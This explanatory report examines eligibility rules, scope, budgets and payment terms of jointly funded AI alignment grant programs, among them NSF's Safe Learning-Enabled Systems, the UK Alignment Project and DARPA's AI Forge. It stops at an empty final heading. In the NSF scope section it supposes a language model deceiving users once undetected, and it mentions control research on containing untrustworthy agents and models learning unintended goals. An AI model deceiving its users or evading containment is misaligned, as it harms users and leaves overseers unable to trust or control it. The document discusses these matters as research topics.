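# Who can apply to jointly funded AI alignment grant programs, and who gets the money

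## What jointly funded alignment grants are and how their rules select applicants

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including when the systems are highly capable. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body behind the largest program covered here, describes the field as studying how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. Much of the reason to fund this research now is that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. The work draws on several disciplines. For example, AISI is funding the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, along with their colleagues, to apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.

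A jointly funded program pays for such work with money from two or more separate bodies, such as a government agency and a foundation. One reason to pool money is to create a larger program. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, a news report of July 2025, put the previous year's spending on technical alignment and oversight by Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, at around $12 million. (Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy is also its main funder.) The new British fund opened with the equivalent of $20 million. A single body can also fund a large program. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had already announced a £59 million project of its own, Safeguarded AI.

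The funders give other reasons. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government argued that people will adopt AI only if they trust it, and that alignment research builds that trust. OpenAI, which gave the same fund $7.5 million, wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that companies like it are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in much conceptual and theoretical work. It also wanted outside teams to pursue ideas that would still matter if the dominant methods stopped working. The fund was also a practical choice because AISI already had proposals that experts had reviewed. These are the donors' public accounts of their own motives, and they would probably leave out any unflattering ones.

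### Two forms of joint funding

In the single-agency form, one agency runs the program under its own rules and a partner adds money. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, did this with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), allowed the partners to observe the review and read the proposals, panel summaries and anonymized reviews. NSF managed the review and made the awards. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would then regrant the money to researchers.

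A donor who funds grants through an agency also accepts that agency's limits on who can apply. Whatever the partners could have done with the money on their own, once NSF held it, it could go only to the hosts NSF admitted, which were universities and non-profits in the United States.

AISI's Alignment Project is a consortium, in which several funders share one application route and divide the grants among themselves. Applicants use a single government portal and one set of forms. A panel assesses the full proposals, but AISI states in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* that each funder may also score them by its own criteria. In *How to apply*, AISI describes its own grant agreement as standard and non-negotiable, and warns that other funders may issue different terms. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, the Canadian AI Safety Institute contributed up to $1 million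 through CIFAR specifically for Canadian research. A team in Toronto would therefore have one more possible funder than a team in Nairobi that filled in the same form. Applicants can't tell from the published eligibility rule which funders could pay them.

Some programs do not fit neatly into one form. OpenAI stated that its contribution neither created a new selection process nor influenced the existing one, so its role in the consortium was much like Open Philanthropy's at NSF. AI companies and foundations paid into the AI Safety Fund, but a private administrator ran it. That was first the Meridian Institute, and the Frontier Model Forum took over after Meridian announced its closure in June 2025, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum is an industry body whose founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, are also donors to the fund. Applicants deal with one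 administrator, as they would at NSF, but this one represents companies whose products the grantees may be testing.

### The main programs

The table below lists five programs. Only the Alignment Project is entirely about alignment; the others cover neighbouring or wider parts of AI safety where an alignment researcher might reasonably apply. The Systemic AI Safety Grants, for example, concern the infrastructure and institutions in which people deploy AI. AISI ran them with two UK public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, according to *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from the University of Cambridge data-science centre C2D3. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, so the total is at most £4 million. The newest of the five programs is a call on the risks of many AI agents interacting, announced in the Cooperative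 AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.

| Program | Funders | Launched | Total money | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | 2023 | $20 million planned | Archived |
| AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn | 2023 | Over $10 million | Two rounds made; remainder kept for narrowly scoped projects |
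| Systemic AI Safety Grants | AISI, Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, Innovate UK | 2024 | Up to £4 million | Closed |
| Alignment Project | AISI and 15 partners, among them OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2025 | Over £27 million | Closed |
| Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World | Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA, Google.org | 2026 | Up to $10 million | Applications closed in August 2026 |

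In February 2026, AISI and the UK government both promised a second Alignment Project round for that summer, but it did not take place. By August, AISI's page for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, carried a notice that a similar program in 2026 was unlikely, though the institute expected to run "further academic grant programs". It is unclear whether "academic" programs would accept companies and small non-profits.

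Funders reuse rules from closed rounds, so those rounds are still worth studying. AISI's *Grants* describes its earlier Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with a two-stage application and monthly payments for completed work. The Alignment Project opened that July with both features.

### Five points of exclusion

These programs mostly pay organisations. The host organisation is the legal entity that signs the grant agreement, receives the money and is responsible for it. The first way a program can exclude researchers is by restricting what kinds of entity may be hosts. NSF left companies off its list of permitted hosts. The UK AI Security Institute admitted them on additional terms, but every applicant had to confirm that the host was an academic institution, a registered non-profit or a commercial entity. Four researchers working together without a registered organisation would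 probably not fit any of these categories, even though the institute invited applications on its website from any "independent team worldwide".

An organisation that cannot host a grant may be able to join another organisation's, for example through a subaward, which is money the host passes on for part of the work. NSF required a list of everyone involved in a project, and its sample list includes entries for a subawardee and an unpaid collaborator from a corporation. The outside organisation must find a willing host, and the host holds the agreement with the funder.

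Country is a separate condition, which can apply to the host institution, the applicant or part of the funding. NSF applied it to the host institution, and a US university had to justify spending grant money even at its own branch campus abroad. Applicants for the Systemic AI Safety Grants had to be in the UK, but their teams could include people elsewhere, according to a Research Connect listing, *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon*. In the Alignment Project, the country condition applied only to the Canadian money, and the rest of the fund was open to applicants worldwide.

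Eligibility also depends on the lead applicant's job. The lead applicant is the named person responsible for the project, whom NSF calls the principal investigator. Universities applied to NSF "on behalf of their faculty members", and AISI required the named person to have authority to begin the application for the organisation. A postdoctoral researcher can work at an eligible university and lack that authority. An independent researcher, meaning someone not employed by a university, non-profit or company that could host a grant, has no institution to sign the application. Funders can choose to accept independent researchers, as the Cooperative AI Foundation did when its 2026 call invited "independent or academic researchers and institutions". Employment can also disqualify people because of conflicts of interest. NSF barred the staff of its two philanthropic partners from taking any part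 in a proposal, paid or unpaid.

A scope rule restricts the research topic, which can also filter applicants by discipline even if the rule names none. NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. It also required a plan to validate the proposed techniques through simulation, prototyping and integration with actual learning systems. An economist with a purely theoretical project could meet every condition on applicants and still have little to put in that plan. AISI asked two much broader questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. It encouraged people who were unsure about their topic to apply anyway. The project by Bergemann and Morris fits easily within AISI's scope but would probably have been hard to fit within NSF's.

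Overheads are the remaining obstacle, and they can stop an applicant who has passed every formal test. Also called indirect costs, they are the costs of running the host organisation that are charged to the grant, such as rent, accounting and the personnel office. If a funder doesn't cover them in full, the host has to pay the difference, and a host without reserves may refuse to sign. NSF's call set no special limit on overheads.

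The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, meaning after the work has been done and reported, so the host must first spend its own money. It gives advances only in exceptional circumstances. Suppose a non-profit wins £600,000 for twelve months and spends £50,000 a month. If checking the first report and transferring the money takes another month, the non-profit will have spent £100,000 before it receives anything. A large university can easily cover that, but an organisation with three employees may not have that much in the bank.

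AISI also expected projects to begin within two weeks of signing the agreement, which suits an existing team better than a professor who still has to recruit one.

### Barred, rejected and never applied

A researcher may lack a grant for one of three reasons, which are easy to confuse. Some applicants are barred because they fail a condition that the funder checks before judging the idea. NSF describes their proposals as "returned without review". Others are reviewed and rejected on merit. Others never apply, so the funder has no record of them.

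Even a funder's own records may not separate ineligible applicants from those rejected for other reasons. NSF returned proposals that lacked a required section heading as well as those from ineligible applicants, so a count of returned proposals would include both. AISI checked eligibility and reviewed quality in the same first stage, so a count of first-stage failures would also combine the two.

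Non-applicants are the hardest group to study and may well be the largest. Some probably read the rules and decided they had no chance, and others were probably put off by the payment terms. Others may never have heard of the call. The Alignment Project, for example, took applications for six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September 2025, when many academics are away. Sometimes there is no open call. In *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the Frontier Model Forum announced that the fund's initial grants would go to "solicited grantees", people the fund had approached itself. Researchers outside that group were neither barred nor rejected in the usual sense.

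What a funder should change depends on why applicants go unfunded. Widening the eligibility rule helps people the old rule barred. It does nothing for applicants who lost on merit, though a bigger budget might help them, and it does little for a small non-profit that cannot wait two months for its money.

### What the evidence can show about cause

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether these rules decide who enters alignment research, and the most reliable is the text of the rules. It shows who could not apply on a given date, but not how many people wanted to. A funder's published texts can also conflict. In its guidance, AISI gave successful applicants two weeks to return the signed agreement, but on its website it gave them one week.

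Worked cases apply the real rules to invented applicants. They show how conditions combine, as when a non-profit meets the eligibility rules but then runs out of cash. Because the applicants are invented, the cases are not evidence of how common such applicants are, and where a rule is vague, the result depends on how one reads it.

Records of applications and awards usually don't include the reasons for the patterns in them. All eleven projects in NSF's first announcement of awards came from US universities or their research institutes. The eligibility rule explains why no companies or foreign universities hosted projects, but it doesn't explain the absence of independent non-profits, which NSF allowed to apply. A list of winners doesn't show whether any non-profits applied and lost or whether none applied.

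Studies of grants come closest to isolating cause, particularly when they use a natural experiment, in which an accident of policy or timing lets researchers compare similar people who were treated differently. A researcher might follow applicants who scored just above and just below a funding line. The two groups should be nearly alike at the start, so the money plausibly caused any later difference in what they work on. However, this comparison covers only applicants who reached review and leaves out everyone whom the rules barred or discouraged. Results from other sciences may also apply poorly to alignment, where a researcher who misses a grant might do similar work at an AI company.

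## Rule texts: the US National Science Foundation's programs

NSF has helped set up two programs that can fund alignment research. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, its 2023 program with two foundations, largely followed NSF's ordinary rules for research grants. AI Forge, announced in 2026, is a partnership with the US military's research agency and works quite differently. Non-profit laboratories could lead projects in the 2023 program but cannot lead them in AI Forge. The 2023 program also did not cover defending AI models against attackers, which makes up a third of AI Forge's first research agenda.

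### Who could submit a proposal in 2023

The 2023 call was open to universities and colleges with US accreditation and a US campus, including two-year community colleges, and to non-profit research organisations located in the United States. A common summary, that the call was for US academics only, leaves out the second group. NSF's examples of these non-profits were museums, observatories, research laboratories and professional societies, provided they were "directly associated with educational or research activities". A non-profit laboratory in California that studies the inner workings of language models would have qualified without a university partner, but an advocacy group that mainly writes policy briefs probably would not.

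The list was exhaustive, so companies, foreign organisations and individuals could not submit.

Small non-profits could still find the process harder than universities did. NSF skipped the preliminary stage and asked for a full proposal, with a project description of up to 15 pages, so a laboratory with four staff had to do all the writing before it heard anything from NSF. Reviewers also considered whether the lead applicant had adequate resources, either at its own organization or through collaborators. They scored each project's benefits to society, which could include science education and training, and a university with students can easily point to both. NSF aimed to decide within six months and warned applicants that they hired staff at their own risk before the grant was signed.

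NSF prohibited voluntary cost sharing, in which a host offers to pay for part of the project. This helped poorer hosts because richer universities couldn't strengthen their proposals by adding their own money.

### Foreign partners, unaffiliated researchers and citizenship

For matters the call did not cover, NSF referred applicants to the edition of its general rulebook, the *Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide*, in force at each deadline. Under that guide, NSF generally funds only the American part of an international project. A US host that wants to send money abroad, through a subaward or a consultancy, has to justify it, usually by showing that the foreign partner offers something essential that US researchers can't readily get at home. Access to an unusual dataset might be enough, but skill in alignment research probably wouldn't be unless the host could explain why nobody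 in the United States could do the same work.

The guide also discourages applications from unaffiliated individuals, mainly because recipients of federal money must meet federal standards for managing it. Such individuals could not apply directly to this program. An independent researcher could still join someone else's proposal as a paid or unpaid consultant, and a host could presumably also hire them. In both cases the researcher needed a professor or a non-profit director who already wanted to work with them, which is difficult for someone new to the field to find.

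The call had no nationality condition, and NSF's ordinary research grants generally don't have one either, because the institution is the applicant. A Chinese or Brazilian citizen on the faculty of a US university could therefore lead a project, but an American citizen employed by a university in Toronto could not.

### Limits on people

NSF set no limit on the number of proposals from one organisation, but a person could take part in only one proposal per deadline, whether as lead applicant, co-lead, senior team member or consultant. The text is inconsistent about enforcing this limit, because it also has NSF accepting the first two proposals it receives from anyone who exceeds it, so a cautious applicant would have assumed a limit of one. Over the life of the program, nobody could hold a leading or senior role on more than two awards.

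These limits stop a few well-known professors from collecting most of the grants. They covered consultants as well as leaders, and in 2023 few people had worked on alignment for long. If five computer-science teams with no background in alignment all wanted the same experienced researcher as a consultant, only one could have her at each deadline. The limits probably spread the money across more teams but made it harder for each new team to find an experienced adviser.

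NSF's bar on employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was stricter than most conflict-of-interest rules, since it did not allow them even to write a letter of support. The bar applied only to employees, so a non-profit that already received grants from Open Philanthropy could apply like anyone else, and the call included no instruction for reviewers to treat it differently.

### Grant sizes and the planned budget

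NSF offered two sizes of grant. Foundation projects could have a total budget of up to $800,000 and last up to three years. Synergy projects could have between $800,001 and $1.5 million and last up to four years. NSF expected to make up to five Foundation awards and four Synergy awards at each of its two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024.

Five grants of $800,000 ($4 million) and four of $1.5 million ($6 million) add up to the $10 million NSF planned for each year. Over two years, the planned $20 million would fund about 18 projects if every team asked for the maximum. The $5 million that Open Philanthropy recommended would be a quarter of the $20 million, assuming NSF counted it towards that total.

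The donors could also follow the work after the awards, because NSF shared the annual and final project reports with both foundations.

Grants of both sizes last long enough to support a doctoral student for most of a degree, so the program suits a professor who wants to start a new line of work and has to train people to do it. The worked cases cover how far $800,000 goes in different kinds of organisation.

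### How the scope rule selected disciplines

An applicant who met all of these conditions also had to fit a topic narrower than the word "safety" suggests. NSF wanted each proposal to address the end-to-end safety of a learning-enabled system, meaning one with machine-learning components. The applicant had to define safety precisely for the whole system, either mathematically, with error bounds, or from measurements. They also had to list the conditions in the environment under which the safety claim would hold, offer automated or partly automated techniques for checking how far the system met the definition, and plan to test those techniques on actual systems.

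For example, a project on a delivery drone that uses a neural network to recognise obstacles would clearly have every part the proposal requires. The team could define safety as fewer than a set number of collisions per thousand flights. Its environmental assumptions might be daylight and wind below a certain speed. The team could build a tool that searches for combinations of weather and obstacles in which the network fails, test the tool in simulation and then fly a small drone.

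Suppose another team wants to know whether a language model will deceive its users once it can do so undetected. This is a central question in alignment, but it fits the format badly. Researchers disagree about what counts as deception in a model, so a definition with error bounds is hard to write. The relevant environment is any possible conversation with the model. And the systems the team worries about most may not exist yet, in which case the team can't experiment on them.

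These requirements favour control engineers, statisticians, robotics specialists and researchers in formal verification, which proves properties of programs, because they already specify and test complex systems. The methods NSF gave as examples include program analysis, testing, simulation and statistical reasoning. Three divisions of its computing directorate ran the program. The requirements leave little room for economists, philosophers or psychologists, except as members of a team led by computer scientists. Psychology had a small opening because NSF counted reliability under human error as a form of safety.

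NSF does not appear to have designed the program to keep alignment out. Its list of dangers included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to a definition of misalignment. It named methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models as one possible route to safety, and it included general-purpose systems that others adapt to many uses, such as language models. NSF acknowledged that proving safety for every possible input may be impossible, and it accepted evidence from realistic but pessimistic tests instead. Alignment researchers could compete, but they had to present their work as engineering with a measurable safety claim.

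The validation rule was stricter for Synergy grants, which were larger than Foundation grants. NSF rejected Synergy proposals without review if they had no experiment on an actual learning-enabled system. A mathematician with a theory of safe learning therefore had a better chance with a Foundation project, though that also required a validation plan. Teams could use small test systems, such as a model that fits on a few processors, which mattered in 2023 because few universities could train or run the largest models.

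NSF gave no reason for excluding research on security against adversaries, and the boundary is hard to draw. Researchers who study jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions) and researchers who study how self-driving cars handle unusual weather both look for rare inputs that cause failures. NSF welcomed work on rare and extreme events, so much the same technique could be in or out of scope depending on whether the proposal mentioned an attacker. Careful applicants could word their proposals to fit. People whose publications and reputation are in computer security would have found this harder, and many of them may not have applied.

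### AI Forge and its sponsors

Security came back into scope three years later. On 1 June 2026, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, opened a program to universities. Its announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), describes the program as a joint creation of DARPA and NSF. The two agencies work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The idea came from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended a program of this kind, led by DARPA.

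The program began with three research areas: interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Although it is a defence program, much of its content overlaps with alignment research. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the report that sets out the research challenges, defines control as techniques for building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent". One challenge concerns models that learn a different goal from the one their developers intended. Another is to build sandboxes, or closed environments, that would contain even an untrustworthy AI agent. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, republished a letter from DARPA's program manager and recommended the program as a way to get alignment research into government and military use.

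The challenges are nonetheless tied to military needs. DARPA wants explanations that an operator can use during a mission and controls that work without slowing it down. It argues that private industry neglects these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This is plausible for controls that must work across levels of classified information, but less so for sandboxing agents in general, since any company that sells agents has a commercial reason to contain them.

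It is unclear how far AI Forge is jointly funded. The National Science Foundation's *NSF and DARPA release new report and RFI* describes a joint research and development program but gives no figure for either agency's share of the funding. In its announcement, DARPA says only that a forum of universities, companies and government bodies will "fund, guide, and manage" the projects.

### Who runs the forum, and what AI companies do in it

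*About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the vendor that operates the program's online portal, describes the forum's procedure. Riverside Research publishes each call, collects the abstracts and passes them to the AI Forge Governing Council. The Council chooses teams to present their projects at a Pitch Day, then picks the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. At the end, the teams demonstrate their results to the Council.

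According to *AI Forge*, DARPA's main page for the program, a nonprofit will administer the forum. That nonprofit is presumably Riverside Research, since it does the administrative work.

In AI Forge, a council makes the selection instead of NSF's usual peer review. In 2023 NSF normally sought reviews from three to ten outside experts on each proposal and sent them to applicants with the reviewers' names removed. GovSignals lists thirteen government sponsors of AI Forge, most of them military or intelligence bodies, but doesn't name the council's members. Applicants therefore can't easily tell whether academic merit or usefulness to a particular agency will count for more.

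AI companies have a large but vaguely defined role. Eight frontier companies attended the January 2026 workshop where, according to DARPA, participants agreed on the challenges. DARPA also intends to give university teams access to large models and computing power, which in the first cycle came as cloud services. It tells the companies that in return they will gain credibility in national security, help shape how the government verifies AI systems, and benefit from university talent. Companies can also join a university's team if Riverside Research approves, but they can't lead one.

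Access to large models would remove a real obstacle, since many questions about control arise only in capable systems. It would also give AI companies a say in what academics study about their products. GovSignals' list of participants includes government bodies and universities but no AI companies, so it is hard to know which firms have committed anything.

### Who may lead an AI Forge project

The summary "US academics only" is nearly right for AI Forge, since only US universities and military academies can lead projects. According to GovSignals, national laboratories, federally sponsored research centres and non-academic federal agencies cannot take part, even as partners. The non-profit laboratory in California that could have applied in 2023 now needs a university to lead. It could perhaps join as a subawardee or consultant, again with Riverside Research's approval.

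Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. This limit probably excludes more people than any other rule in the program. At a large university, a computer-security group, a robotics laboratory and a professor of machine learning may all have good ideas, but only one of them can submit. The other two can still join teams led by other universities, because such roles don't count towards the limit.

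The university's administration is therefore the first to judge an abstract. A research team may send its abstract directly but must attach a letter of endorsement signed by the administration. If two abstracts arrive from the same university, the forum evaluates only the first one that meets the requirements.

The earlier request for information, in which DARPA asked universities about their capabilities, shows how such internal selection can work. DARPA accepted one response per university and none from individual faculty members. CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026) describes how the university collected contributions from its researchers. It set its deadline six days before DARPA's, gave each researcher 250 words to describe their achievements, and did not guarantee that it would use what they wrote. The request awarded no money, but a university that has to choose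 one abstract for an actual call would need a similar process, and would be likely to favour researchers whom its administrators already know and who have a record of federal contracts. A young researcher who has just turned to alignment could be rejected at this stage and never appear in the forum's records.

The lead applicant must also spend at least 20% of their working time on the project, or an average of one day a week over a year. Most professors can manage this, but it could be difficult for someone with a heavy teaching load. The budget can pay for release from teaching.

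### Nationality, security and intellectual property

In its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA said it expected to limit all key personnel to US citizens and permanent residents. The first call, issued later, was somewhat more open. According to GovSignals, the condition applies only to the lead applicant and co-leads, and others can take part on a temporary visa. A researcher on an H-1B, the usual US visa for skilled foreign workers, may serve as technical lead.

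Each foreign participant needs a separate justification, an additional government form and two identity documents. Permanent residents can lead, but they must file these too. The forum must approve foreign participants before the pitch stage.

This probably hurts new foreign professors most, because many hold temporary visas for their first years in the United States. In 2023 they could submit a proposal to NSF under their own name. In AI Forge they have to find a citizen or permanent resident to lead the project, even when the idea and most of the work are theirs. The paperwork may also lead teams to leave out foreign students and postdocs, although the rules allow them.

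The security conditions are lighter than one might expect from a defence program. DARPA asked universities whether they could handle classified research and a lower category of sensitive government information, but it described the projects as fundamental research, which normally allows open publication. The host needs basic cybersecurity protections, and GovSignals lets universities apply while they are still putting these in place. Winning teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences. These terms are attractive to academics who want to publish, but a university that hopes to earn money from patents may object. DARPA told universities not to respond if they would not accept shared intellectual property.

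### Award sizes and the first cycle

Vendors' summaries of AI Forge usually give a range of $750,000 to $3 million per project. DARPA's request for information gives it as "$750K to $3M or higher", but that document was for planning and did not offer funding. For the first cycle, the forum set a cap of $1.5 million, which includes salaries and overheads but not computing costs, which teams estimate separately.

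The cap equals the largest grant in the 2023 program, but teams have to spend it in a quarter of the time.

| Type of project | Largest budget | Longest duration | Largest budget per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation project (2023) | $800,000 | 3 years | About $267,000 |
| Synergy project (2023) | $1.5 million | 4 years | $375,000 |
| AI Forge, first cycle (2026) | $1.5 million, plus computing | 12 months | $1.5 million |

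A professor can't recruit a doctoral student for a four-year degree on twelve months of funding, and hiring a good postdoc can take half a year. So AI Forge best suits laboratories that already have people who can change projects quickly. DARPA seems to want this. It asked in the request for information whether universities had ever completed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection. Large, short grants may produce results sooner than NSF's older format did, but they are a poor way to bring in researchers who first need a year to learn the field.

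New calls should appear about every six months, and universities that lose can try again. However, the challenges change with each call, so a revised proposal has to fit the new list. For the second cycle, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges instead of fifteen and adds a fourth research area, AI assurance. This area mostly contains topics that were previously under interpretability and control, such as how to check scientific results that exceed human expertise. But the new list also includes control over AI systems that do research and development by themselves, which could suit alignment researchers well.

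DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information, and the portal lists 129 participating institutions. The first cycle is over, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, and the newer page promised a schedule for the next one on 23 October 2026. The portal listed no active projects after the first call closed. It also shows no awards, so the rules are so far the only evidence of whom AI Forge will fund.

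## Rule texts: the UK-led Alignment Project

The Alignment Project accepts almost any registered organisation in any country, including companies, whereas AI Forge accepts only US universities and military academies as leaders. The Alignment Project also sets no limit on how many applications one organisation can send. Its conditions on lead applicants, costs and duration are stricter, and AISI changed some of them while the call was open.

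### The coalition and its money

The UK government announced the fund, worth over £15 million, on 30 July 2025 in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI's partners at the time were the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, two UK public funders (ARIA and UK Research and Innovation, the umbrella body for the research councils), two companies (Anthropic and Amazon Web Services) and three private funders (Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund).

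The partners offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, and venture capital for companies. The government did not say whether the £15 million included the computing credits. If the credits were included, only about £10 million may have been left for everything else.

Other funders could join after the launch, and six had by February 2026: OpenAI, Microsoft, the AI Safety Institute within Australia's industry department, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. AISI put the additional funding at £12 million, which raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase.

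AISI announced this growth five months after it had stopped taking applications, so the new money could fund more or larger grants only for people who had already applied. Anyone who had stayed away because £15 million looked small for a worldwide competition could no longer apply.

One partner, CIFAR, pays for the Canadian grants. According to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, four Canadian projects will each receive $165,000 for one year, possibly followed by a second. Extending all four would bring the total to $1.32 million, more than the $1 million CIFAR has committed. The grants are also near the bottom of the Alignment Project's advertised range of £50,000 to £1 million. If CIFAR was the most likely funder for a team in Toronto, that team could realistically expect far less than the advertised maximum.

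### Which organisations can apply

Applicants had to confirm an eligibility statement before filling in the rest of the form. In it, AISI defined an academic institution as one that can receive money from its own country's research funding agency, such as the research councils in the UK or NSF in the United States. AISI therefore did not have to decide which universities in Kenya or Brazil were genuine. The definition is also wider than the ordinary meaning of "academic". NSF accepted proposals from non-profit laboratories in 2023, so such a laboratory would probably count as academic under this definition.

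A non-profit had to be a legal entity run for a collective, public or social benefit and registered as such in its country. A for-profit was any primarily commercial organisation. AISI added detail in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a list of answers to applicants that it published at the launch and revised two weeks later. University spin-offs, for example, could apply.

New groups may find it hard to meet the registration requirement. For example, three researchers who plan to found a charity but haven't yet registered it can't supply the registration number required on the form. AISI would not pay for them to register, because *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes all the costs of setting up a new entity, including legal fees, a bank account and a website. These costs are usually small, but the group has to pay them before it knows whether it will win a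 grant.

Every applicant also had to pass due diligence checks on its legal registration and financial viability. AISI would stop an application if the checks suggested fraud or financial instability. It gave no threshold for instability, and a two-year-old non-profit with a single donor could look unstable even if its work is good.

In other respects the fund was easy to apply to. It had no nationality condition, and several groups at one university could apply separately, without the internal competition that AI Forge requires. The first-stage form asked for up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget, along with five relevant research outputs. A laboratory with four staff could probably complete it in a few days. NSF had asked for up to 15 pages at the start. AISI also let applicants submit the form before they had all the necessary approvals from their own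 organisation.

### Who can lead a project

The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant. AISI noted that universities typically don't employ their doctoral students, who could therefore join projects but not lead them. If a shortlisted application named a student as leader, AISI would ask the team to put forward an employed member instead.

This rule affects countries differently. Dutch universities employ many of their doctoral students, while most British doctoral students live on stipends. A student in Amsterdam might therefore be able to lead a project that a student in Oxford could not. A postdoc with nine months left on a fixed-term contract could lead a six-month project, but the university would have to extend the contract before the postdoc could lead an eighteen-month one.

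When the call opened, AISI listed only people affiliated with organisations as eligible in the first version of its clarifications and did not address anyone else. It held a webinar on 11 August and included questions asked there in the second version. In that version, AISI wrote that teams of one or two people could apply, that it had no preference for larger teams, and that it would usually pair independent researchers with an organisation to receive and manage the grant.

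Researchers without a registered organisation, who seemed to fit none of the fund's categories, now had a possible way to apply. But AISI named no organisations willing to host them, and it would decide case by case whether to pair a researcher with one. It also still defined affiliation as an employment contract and didn't explain whether the host would have to employ the researcher. A careful reader could still have concluded that applying alone was pointless.

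Joining someone else's project was a safer route. Collaborators could be individual consultants with no connection to the host. The host would pay them and bear the risk if they failed to deliver. As with NSF, the researcher first had to find a project leader willing to include them.

If the lead applicant moves to another university, the funding agreement ends, because the first university signed it. AISI did not mention any way to transfer the money. This will rarely matter over six months, but over two years it could easily matter to a postdoc or junior professor, who may have to choose between the grant and a better job. A tenured professor is less likely to face that choice.

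### Investment instead of a grant for companies

Only some of the funders would consider applications from companies, and AISI did not list which ones. It told companies that they might receive venture capital instead of a grant, which means an investor gives them money in exchange for a share in the company. Universities and non-profits would typically receive grants.

Grants and venture capital suit different work. A venture investor normally needs a company to become much more valuable, which a start-up selling monitoring software for AI agents might do. A company formed by three mathematicians to study whether one AI system can reliably check another probably wouldn't, even if its research is better. The mathematicians would do better to register as a non-profit or find a university to host them.

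Publication could also be harder for companies with investors. AISI left publication restrictions to be settled case by case but warned that commercial considerations might apply to projects backed by venture capital. Grant holders keep the intellectual property they create, but they must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. This is a larger concession for a company whose only asset is its method than for academics, who intend to publish anyway.

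Companies that sought an ordinary grant faced a limit under the UK's Subsidy Control Act 2022, which restricts how governments can support businesses. An enterprise could be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in the previous three financial years under the Act's rules on small subsidies. AISI did not say whether the new grant counted towards this limit. If it did, even a company with no earlier subsidies could receive at most £315,000, less than a third of the fund's usual maximum.

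The limit depends more on what an organisation does than on its legal form. AISI wrote that the limit generally does not apply to universities and non-profits, but gave the example of a research body that may count as an enterprise because it sells AI models. A non-profit that earns part of its income by testing models for AI companies would be wise to check whether the limit applies.

### What the money covers and when it arrives

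The fund pays all of a project's eligible costs, so the host does not have to contribute. AISI let hosts claim no overheads, claim 20% of labour costs without further paperwork, or calculate their actual overheads and submit the figures for review. The 20% option adds £60,000 to a project with £300,000 of labour costs. That may be enough for a small non-profit in a rented office. A university with much higher overheads would need to calculate them and could not be sure that AISI would accept the result. Only the host could claim overheads, which makes joining a project less attractive to a second organisation.

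Foreign hosts also face a currency risk that British hosts paying their staff in pounds do not. AISI pays in pounds and required every budget in pounds, converted at the exchange rate on the day of application. It also excluded contingency costs. If a US non-profit wins £600,000 and the pound then falls by 5% against the dollar, the non-profit loses the equivalent of £30,000 and has no reserve in the budget to cover it.

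AISI made monthly payments in arrears, tied to reports on agreed milestones. A team that builds software can usually show some progress each month, but a theorist may spend three months on a proof and learn only that it fails. AISI promised to keep reporting proportionate to the size of the grant, so a theorist could perhaps agree on milestones such as a written account of what had failed.

If a team cannot complete its project and has no valid reason, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. The host will already have spent most of that money on salaries, so a small organisation would have to repay it from other income.

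AISI was willing to consider one payment in advance. At first it consistently described this as an exception. In the revised clarifications, it did so in one answer but wrote in another only that an advance would depend on need. A small non-profit therefore had good reason to ask about an advance.

These terms may not apply to every grant. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes AISI, published a model agreement for applicants to read in advance, but it covers only the projects DSIT funds itself. Applicants funded by another organisation may have to sign a different contract.

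### How long a project can last

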